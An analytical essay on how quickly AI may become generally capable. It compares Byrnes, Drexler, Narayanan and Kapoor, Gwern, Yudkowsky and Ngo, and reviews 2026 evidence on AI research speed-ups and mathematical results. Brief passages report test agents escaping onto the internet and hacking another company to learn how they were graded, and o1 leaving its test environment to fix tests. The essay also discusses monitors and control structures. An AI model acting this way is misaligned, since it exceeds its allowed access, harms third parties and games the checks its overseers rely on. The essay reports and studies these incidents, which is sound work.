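LeCun argued in 2023 that small errors multiply, so a model that gets one word in a thousand wrong would almost never produce a correct 10,000-word answer. But this holds only for errors that go uncorrected, and models have learned to detect and correct many of theirs. The failure of this argument is little evidence about whether AI needs a world model. His mistake about the table counts more against his view, because he had argued that text contains too little about the physical world, and it evidently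 contains more than he thought.

A failed prediction should count more against a theory the more strongly the theory implied it. Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that models will remain unable to do a task, and a rival theory gives 40%. If a model then does the task, the odds on the first theory relative to its rival fall to a third of what they were. If both theories had given the same chance, the odds would not have changed.

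Theorists can also protect a theory from contrary evidence by how they define its terms. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and treated it as different in kind from earlier language models, which protects his claim about those models but makes it less useful for predicting their successors. Byrnes's prediction is easier to prove wrong because it covers language models with reinforcement learning, tools and any other additions. In 2023, however, he listed reinforcement learning among the things language models lacked. Developers then added a great deal of it and abilities rose sharply, which suggests he was right about its importance but underestimated how much language models could gain from it.

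Few of Byrnes's predictions have clearly failed, partly because he has made few that could fail. In 2023 he described his forecasting record as basically nonexistent. The broad theory has not been refuted, but the record gives little reason to trust anyone's list of things that language models will never do.

### Why the view gives little comfort

Even if these researchers are right, AI stays narrow only until someone finds the missing algorithm. Byrnes guesses that this will take 5 to 25 years. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel, who also thinks current models lack essential abilities, expects AGI within a decade or two.

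Alexander offers a rough calculation based on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. The usual formula puts the chance of no comparable breakthrough in the next *t* years at *T* / (*T* + *t*). The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old when he wrote, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The chance of a decade without such an advance is 47% for one like the transformer and 62% for one like deep learning. Each of these figures rests on a single past breakthrough, and the next breakthrough might not be the one that agents need. Still, they show that AI could need a new paradigm and get one soon.

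Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden. He estimates that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one far more capable than people. He thinks the new kind of AI could be trained from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used for leading models in 2022, so tens of thousands of groups could build it.

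His reason is that language models get human knowledge easily by imitation, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Its developers would have solved the hard part by the time it could do any notable intellectual work. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and, he says, very little more to go far beyond it.

A critic disputes this in a detailed reply to Byrnes's essay. The critic writes that someone could explain the core of a language model in 30 pages, yet getting from there to today's systems took years of research. The critic also argues that early versions of a new method would be inefficient, so companies would first run them on huge clusters, probably combined with language models, and people would have advance warning. Even in Go, the critic estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman took 30 to 300 times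 more computation. Byrnes's figures also depend on his views about how the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. The critic has the better argument about suddenness, but a transition that takes several years would still be fast for governments, and it could begin at any time.

### Limits on training runs

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause in training giant AI models. Byrnes wants dangerous AI to come later, but he thought such a pause would probably backfire if language models were not the route to it. In that case, he thought, progress would depend on better algorithms, and the computing power already in use would be more than enough. A limit on model size would push researchers towards algorithms and make the frontier cheaper to reach, so more companies and academics could compete there on clever ideas instead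 of scale.

Consistent with this argument, Alexander thinks the leading labs won't risk trying new paradigms while bigger language models keep getting better, but will quickly try every idea they have if those improvements stop. A legal limit could also push them to try those ideas.

Byrnes also lists reasons a pause could slow progress toward dangerous AI. It would leave researchers with weaker AI assistants and companies with less profit to spend on research, and some algorithms may be impossible to find without very large experiments. If he is wrong about language models, a pause would also slow the dangerous systems directly. On balance, he thought a pause would speed up algorithmic progress, but he was not very confident.

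The argument about assistants has become stronger since then. Byrnes expected language models to help invent a new paradigm only in the way programming tools and search engines do. Disproving Erdős's conjecture went well beyond that. If language models can solve research problems in mathematics, they may also help find the missing algorithm, and holding them back could delay its discovery.

Byrnes would rather slow the development of algorithms directly. He asks researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He doesn't expect this to delay transformative AI by much.

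## The view that AI will be many tools and services, not one agent

Byrnes and other critics of language models think that an agent needs something today's AI lacks. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people could do without such an agent. In a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that a large enough collection of AI services could do everything people want from a general-purpose agent. AI as a whole might then surpass people at every task, even though no single system had general agency.

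### How research turns out new services

Drexler uses "service" to mean any task that a system performs for someone, such as translating a letter or recognizing speech. To develop a new service, somebody has to find out what the client wants, propose a design, build and test it, watch how it performs and fix it. Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate any human task, it can gradually automate these tasks too. By 2017 software was already finding better designs for neural networks, though people still decided what kinds of design it should search through. As more development work becomes automatic, new services arrive faster and cover more of the economy. He calls the end point comprehensive AI services.

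Improvements in AI can then speed up further improvements without any system modifying itself. One tool might design a faster chip, and a second tool, running on that chip, might find a better way to train neural networks. Engineers might then use that method to train a new chip-design tool, leaving the old one unchanged. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes a fifth less time than the one before. The second round would take 9.6 months and the third 7.7, and the total would stay under five years however many rounds followed. Real research would run into physical limits long before the rounds became very short. Drexler thinks a machine that rewrites itself would be harder to build than a set of separate tools, because it would need all the same research skills and would also have to combine them in one system.

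Human checking could slow the loop down. If people spent three months checking each round, there could be at most four rounds a year. Drexler answers that basic research on algorithms needs little human guidance, so people can concentrate on the products that companies release.

He also separates learning from competence, which bears on Byrnes's complaint that language models stop learning after training. We call a child intelligent because she can learn, but we judge an expert by what he can already do. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Likewise, a driverless car doesn't need to learn on the road if its maker collects experience from the whole fleet, retrains the software and sends out an update. This works well when thousands of cars face similar roads. It would work less well for a manager's job at one particular firm, because there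 aren't thousands of similar jobs to collect experience from.

### Why a superhuman translator needs no goals

Drexler's main example of a safe superhuman service is translation. The system receives a text, produces a translation and stops. Knowing more psychology, history and chemistry would make it a better translator, so the ideal one might know more about the world than any person does. But if its developers score it only on the quality of the translation and on how little computation it uses, any computation it spends on other things, such as acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown, lowers its score.

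Drexler extends the argument to advice. Developers could score a planning service on how well its plan would work if the client adopted it, rather than on whether the client adopts it. Making a bad plan sound attractive would then not raise the service's score. But firms that sell advice have a reason to reward whatever their customers like, and Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

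His argument shows that a superhuman translator can lack goals in the world, but not that every way of training one would produce such a system. A developer who starts from a model trained on many other tasks may get a translator that retains some behaviors learned from those tasks.

### A factory as a chain of services

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his model, Drexler argues that projects lasting years no more need an agent than translation does, because institutions already run such projects with no single mind in charge. Planning teams propose alternatives, leaders choose between them, separate units carry out limited tasks, and monitors report problems. People reached the Moon this way, though nobody understood every part of the project.

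He would give AI systems roles within the same pattern. Several models compete to produce plans and criticize one another's. People choose a plan, with AI advisers to point out problems and trade-offs. Specialized systems then do the work within fixed budgets and limits of authority, and other systems check the results. The table applies this pattern to a company considering building a battery factory.

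| Stage | What AI services provide | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecasts of demand, costs and competition | Whether to build at all, and how much money to risk |
| Site | A ranked list of sites, with the drawbacks of each | Which site to buy, after meeting the neighbours |
| Design | Competing designs, each with a rival model's criticisms | Which design to use, and how to trade cost against safety and pollution |
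| Permits | Draft applications and answers to questions | Whether to grant the permits (officials) |
| Purchasing | Comparisons of suppliers and draft contracts | Whether to sign contracts above a set value |
| Construction | Schedules, instructions for machines, inspections | Whether to change the budget, deadline or design |
| Start-up | Tests and diagnosis of faults | When the plant is safe to open |
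| Operation | Routine control, maintenance and reports | Whether to expand, change the product or close |

Each service delivers a definite product and then stops. The managers pursue the larger goal over time. They remember why they wanted a factory, notice when battery prices collapse, and abandon the plan if they must.

Coordination is the hardest job to fit into Drexler's scheme. When concrete arrives late on a construction project, someone has to reschedule the electricians, renegotiate a delivery and judge whether the delay matters. Drexler allows for services that coordinate other services. But a coordinator that managed the project for two years, recovered from every setback and asked people only for a few signatures would have most of what general agency involves. It would differ only in that people had set its purpose, budget, authority and end date.

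Drexler expects people to hand over fast tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields but to keep strategic ones, where speed matters less, the stakes are higher and they have time to evaluate advice. That is plausible while the rest of a project is slow. If building a factory takes 24 months of work and 3 months of deliberation, skipping deliberation saves only 11% of the time. If AI and robots reduce the work to 3 months, deliberation takes half the total time, and a rival that skips it finishes twice as fast.

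### One model behind many services

Companies now build a foundation model, a very large model trained on a broad range of data, and then adapt it to many uses with little extra work. The same model may translate, write code and draft contracts. Many readers had taken the 2019 report to mean that developers would instead train a separate system for each task.

If companies could adapt one general model to many tasks at little expense, automation would spread much more suddenly than in a world of separate services, because most of the cost would be paid only once. To use invented figures, suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion, and companies would automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still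 costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion. Only a few companies could afford to build the underlying models.

A common origin also weakens one of Drexler's safeguards. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on critics and monitors to catch other systems' mistakes, so that no single component has to be trustworthy. Three checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they are copies of one model and miss the same errors. Drexler therefore recommends checkers with different training, but a market with few suppliers limits how different they can be. Having few suppliers does give regulators fewer companies to watch.

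The rest of Drexler's model holds up better. He never required a system to know only its own task, and his ideal translator has broad knowledge. Foundation models refute his picture of separately built services, but people can still use one general model as a set of services, each with a limited role. Large models also cost more to run than small ones, so companies have a reason to make compact, specialized versions for routine work.

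### Whether today's agents fit the model

AI companies now sell agents that can work for hours with a browser, a command line and other software. Drexler sees them as evidence for his view. According to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, "agentic" products organize work on particular tasks and do not pursue aims of their own. It adds that the best results increasingly come from systems that combine several models and tools. A programming agent fits this description when it accepts an assignment, works within limits set by its user, delivers the result and stops.

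Critics see the opposite trend. Drexler's services resembled separate firms in a market, but a thousand agents may all be copies of one model, with the same training and tendencies. If those copies cooperated, they would behave more like one large agent than like an economy. Longer assignments also give people fewer chances to make decisions.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked another company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This counts against Drexler's claim that limited tasks give a system no reason to seek access or resources, because the agents' task was limited and they still found that breaking in would help with it. The hack also happened during testing, before any product reached a customer, whereas Drexler's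 2019 report directed most human attention to products.

A defender of Drexler could answer that the agents apparently sought nothing beyond their task, and that the structure around them was weak. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the attack. But then safety depends on companies building that structure, and a leading company had not done so.

People therefore mostly use the agents of 2026 as Drexler's model describes, although companies don't build them that way. A clearer test would be whether a firm that gave one AI system a standing instruction to make money, and let it choose its own projects, outperformed rivals whose managers chose the projects.

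### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect AI to remain a tool, but they argue largely from the history of technology. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society as other powerful technologies have, over decades and through people's choices.

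They separate inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each stage. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by adding electric power to old buildings. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

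Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same pattern in AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are too old to describe present use, but they show that many people can try a technology without relying on it much.

Adoption is even slower where errors can cause serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let mediocre driving software practise on public roads at a large scale, whereas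 AlphaZero could teach itself a board game in hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this a gap between capability and reliability. They and several co-authors have since proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Two agents might each complete 90% of their tasks, but a firm can plan more easily around one that always fails at the same kind of task than around one that fails at random.

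### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor would compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, not unaided people. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where speed of calculation matters so much that a human partner adds almost nothing.

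On this account, people lose control if AI systems first become highly capable and then gain enough power to do catastrophic harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the second step, whereas people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can, and so they try to give AI good aims. A very capable system has little power if it can reach only the files and money its job requires, if other software halts it when it crosses a limit, and if people can reverse what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops to having a person approve every action, because someone who reviews thousands of decisions soon approves them without looking. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it.

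They also think that markets, with help from regulators, will usually punish companies that control their AI poorly. Uber's driverless-car unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Their analysis leaves out military AI, although the pressure to accept weak control may be greatest there.

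The weak point in this argument is that capability can itself be a means to power. A system that hacks or persuades well enough can gain access nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test because they discount experiments in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate willingly. An AI system could therefore beat everyone at ordinary persuasion without disproving the prediction.

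Kapoor and Narayanan have revised some of their views. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argued that AI that improves AI would not lead to superintelligence, because obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. Narayanan is more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He defends the framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, perhaps through such self-improvement, though he still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Two months later, he and Kapoor wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that by underplaying jaggedness they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. The first concession is serious, because their case for lasting control relies on companies using the controls they have. In their defence, they point out that the misbehaving agents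 drew public attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

### How much will change, and how fast

Drexler agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people can control very capable AI through well-designed institutions, without first making every system trustworthy. But he expects AI to change the world far more than they expect it to.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that AI will often get around obstacles to adoption, as companies break jobs into parts that AI can do, replace whole processes at once, and bypass organizations that refuse to adapt. It also considers how rival countries would behave if the resources available to them could grow a thousandfold. It sets no date, but growing that much in 40 years would require growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output would roughly triple.

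Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles are mostly outside the technology, so better AI does not remove them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want to study whether computer simulation and better regulation could shorten the trials. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, which would leave people with the slower part of the work.

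*AI is not normal technology* objects to their reasoning from history, arguing that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, and Drexler's services would help to invent their successors, which electricity never did. But the paper's own argument has a similar gap, because faster research does not by itself speed up permits, trials or construction.

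How fast an industry adopts AI therefore depends largely on whether newcomers can avoid the obstacles that slow existing firms. Drexler is probably closer to the truth about software, where a new company can ignore the habits of the old ones. But a new drug company still has to satisfy the regulator and wait as long as the disease takes to develop, and the battery factory still needs a connection to the power grid. Slow adoption lets firms test their controls in one industry before they rely on them in the next. If adoption is fast, they may come to depend on AI services before they have set up the rival critics, limited permissions and human decisions that Drexler's model requires.

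## The view that general agency arrives anyway

Drexler's proposal works only as long as people keep making the decisions he leaves to them. Many researchers expect people to stop, and expect AI with general agency to follow soon after AI that is superhuman at some tasks. They argue that customers will pay for systems that act on their own, that AI that does AI research will fix its own weaknesses, and that any system good enough at hard science must already be able to plan. Any one of these arguments could be right even if the other two are wrong.

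### Why customers may prefer agents

Gwern's commercial argument is that people become the slowest step in a process as AI improves. A trading program that waits for a person's approval will lose trades to a rival that doesn't. Gwern adds that people can also become the least reliable step. In contests where people play chess with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games.

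Buyers also want results more than advice. A driver asks for directions because she wants to arrive, and she might prefer not to drive at all. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a learner that can choose what to look at needs less data. Suppose a chemist wants to know at what temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, a compound breaks down. If she tests the middle of the remaining range each time, ten tests will locate the temperature to within one degree, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. If she is given results for random temperatures instead, she will need about a thousand. AlphaGo gained in a similar way. It reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman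 only when it played against itself and could explore positions that no person had recorded.

But most of the choices Gwern lists take place inside a computation or a training run, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a question and which examples to learn from. AlphaGo made choices of this kind but could still only play Go. So Gwern gives good reasons to expect systems that direct their own computation to outperform purely passive ones, but such systems need not pursue open-ended goals.

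Some people reply that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and that agency is a thin layer on top. That may be right, but a thin layer should be easy to add, so the argument doesn't support the narrow scenario.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides some evidence from 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool here is a function that lets a language model do something outside itself, such as search a website or send an email. Stein collected the tools from public repositories that follow the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to software. An automated classifier sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it and tools that change something. Stein then estimated how much people used each kind from download counts for packages containing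 42,498 of the tools.

Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of tool use in 16 months. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. AI is also making new tools easier to build. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. These trends fit Gwern's prediction that people will let AI act once it can.

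The download figures are much weaker evidence of general agency. Changing something often means editing a file. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so people mostly let AI act in a field where computers can check much of its work. A download also doesn't show that anyone used the tool. As Stein points out, an agent's independence depends on how its owner sets it up, and its ability to pursue complex goals depends on its underlying model and its memory.

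Defenders of the narrow scenario deny that demand for AI that acts will lead to general agency. Drexler would meet that demand with agents that accept an assignment, finish it and stop. Byrnes could answer that general agency requires an algorithm nobody has found, and that demand cannot produce it. Gwern's argument is strong against the idea that AI will stay narrow because nobody wants anything else, but weak if today's methods cannot produce general agency at all.

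### AI that repairs its own weaknesses

But companies can pay for a search for better methods, and AI can now do part of that work. Suppose agents fail because they lack continual learning. A company could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher to look for an algorithm that fixes this. The copies could also build the practice environments that engineers at firms like Mechanize now build one at a time. The AI researcher would not need general agency to begin, since the company would choose the problem and supply the computers.

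The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this could happen very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

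The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but the dates by which they gave even odds were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts became slightly earlier again in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman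 AI researcher soonest, then gave even odds of one before 2029.

The November update used several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of software research | July or December 2027 |
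| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's latest estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. The paper was also published quickly and warns that the modelling might contain errors, though it says these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

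Their biggest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of reaching that rate by November had been less than 4%.

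The estimate of a doubling depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computation for training, and the growth of training computation has not sped up. So the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour *L* and computation for experiments *C*. If the two matter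 equally, the pace of algorithmic progress *g* is given by

*g* ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

With *C* unchanged, doubling *g* takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls, which is close to her estimate. If better AI keeps making researchers faster, the next improvements could come even sooner.

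Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks these speed-ups are implausibly large. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI's researchers were asked a similar question, and he converts their answers into a speed-up of only 1.3 times. That figure is probably too low here, because the question compared current models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI.

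His point about experiments is stronger. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation, and doubling the usual amount would by itself make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. Some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI may therefore have come from the extra computation.

Whether progress will keep accelerating is a separate question. Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report*: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage but provide little evidence about the second, where a shortage of computation for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

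Models also remain weak at parts of research that are hard to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI system doing research would still depend on people to choose its questions if it couldn't recognize which ones were worthwhile.

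Defenders of the narrow scenario, however, can accept that AI will become superhuman at AI research. They deny that it will then become good at everything else, and Tadepalli notes that METR's findings have no bearing on whether it will. Better research does not by itself produce the records of negotiations, sales and management that Reed thinks AI would need to practise on.

This is a good reply to the forecast that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but a weaker defence of the narrow scenario. General agency requires less than that forecast does, and AI researchers might find methods that learn from much less data. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2032, five years late, it would still have four years to find what agents lack before 2036, when the narrow scenario would have lasted a decade from now.

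### Whether hard science already requires a planner

Both arguments so far assume that AI still lacks something. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that an AI that can do sufficiently hard science will already have the essential part. He debated this in 2021 with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher.

Yudkowsky argues that to solve a very hard problem, a system must search through a vast number of possible steps for the few that lead to the result, foresee obstacles and find ways round them. That kind of thinking works on people and institutions as well as on molecules. Confining the system to answering questions changes little, because someone could connect its answers to machinery, and the same thinking would then direct actions. On this view, a system that could invent a radically new technology could also plan how to gain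 power.

Ngo noted that people had once thought chess needed broad intelligence, until a program with almost no other use mastered it. Go, the video game StarCraft and the prediction of protein structures followed. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research. A system might then be far better than people at science but still much worse at gaining power.

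They also disagreed about why people can do so much more than chimpanzees. Ngo doubted that the human brain had acquired a fundamentally new algorithm, because the two species separated recently and have such similar brains. He put more weight on smaller adaptations that directed human intelligence towards useful skills, and on culture, which let people build on what others had learned. By analogy, AI would get good at whatever its training directed it towards. One commenter objected that predicting the world probably has much more in common with influencing it than science has with surviving among chimpanzees. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because a scientist who plans a long series of experiments uses skills that would also help her run a company.

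Ngo thought the most dangerous systems would come from training on open-ended goals. He expected such training to be a long way off because feedback from the real world takes years and rich artificial environments would be hard to build. Yudkowsky answered that setting a hard problem usually takes much less effort than solving it. The coding experiments by Mehta and colleagues give his answer some support, since practice on ordinary programming tasks also helped with projects that take many hours.

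AI's mathematical results in 2026 might seem to settle the argument in Ngo's favour. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists several AI results, including a proof that solutions of a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. AI produced these proofs without first becoming able to run a business or a government. So a system does not need to be good at everything people do before it can solve research problems that people had failed to solve.

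But Yudkowsky had expected this too, telling Ngo he could easily imagine AI proving one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics before it became dangerous. He did not think the same of designing molecular machines that proteins could build, which he considered a different kind of problem. Since both men expected superhuman mathematics, its arrival is little evidence for either view over the other.

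The proofs are also an imperfect example of ability without agency, because some systems that produce mathematics, such as Claude, also work as coding agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This showed initiative on an assigned task, which is part of general agency, but it did not show that o1 could keep a project going for months.

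Ngo and others reject the inference that an AI able to plan within a science could also plan about the world at large. A long experimental project would test that inference better than mathematics, because materials can behave unexpectedly and the original aim may turn out to be a mistake. Ngo's position would look much stronger if AI could design working molecular machines but still failed at running a small firm, while Yudkowsky's would look much stronger if both abilities appeared together. Even if Ngo were right, that would not establish the narrow scenario, because he expected open-ended training to produce more general agents eventually.

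### Superhuman ability without a single agent

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, informally describe superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of people. They discuss four routes to it, which are bigger models, new methods, AI that improves AI, and large collectives of AI systems. The last route resembles Drexler's model.

They also consider what would happen if AI gained no important new abilities. They estimate that the cost of computation for a given task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford the kind of computation that produced the proofs of 2026, even if general agency had not advanced.

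Tasks that still needed people would delay the rest of the work, and Genewein and colleagues expect these delays to increase the pressure to automate the remaining tasks. The longer AI stayed narrow, the more a company could earn by building the first general agent. Defenders of the narrow scenario can accept both points and still doubt that companies will develop the missing ability just because the reward is large.

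## What tests and real work show so far

The main disagreement about the narrow scenario is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to long, open-ended work. If it does, the mathematical results of 2026 are an early sign of general agency; otherwise, they show only what AI can do when someone can reliably check its answers. Over the past year AI has improved quickly at both kinds of work, though from very different starting points. However, most tests of open-ended work are tidier than real jobs.

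### Mathematics and physics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code for Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

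In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That month, physicists chosen by OpenAI also affirmed the Lean version of its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of forces inside atomic nuclei. The written version is 1,147 pages long (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, took 30 hours to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians first proved in the 1990s (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*).

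Results in theoretical physics are similar. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues collected 50 research calculations, each with a definite final answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, and it can't simply have remembered the answers, because the problems were unpublished. Each answer cost under $3 on average, though a typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers had first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found the mistakes were in the human solutions.

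Mukunda (2026) gives the sceptical reading in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He argues that mathematics, programming and weather forecasting all have plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers, whereas a cancer drug needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Reed's argument leads to the same conclusion. People who expect skill to spread can point out that OpenAI's AI needed 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof checker can confirm a finished step, but the model still has to choose promising approaches and abandon dead ends, as an agent does.

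Both readings fit the results, because the search for a proof is open-ended but checking the finished proof is not. The 9% success rate shows that checking still matters after training. A model that succeeds one time in eleven is very useful if a computer or a referee can discard the failures, but the same success rate would ruin a firm whose manager couldn't tell which decisions were right.

### Freelance projects

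The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether skill spreads, because it includes work that a simple program can't reliably grade, such as animations and architects' drawings. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI agent receives a real freelance project in a field such as graphic design, audio or data analysis, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The score is the share of projects in which they find the AI's work at least as good.

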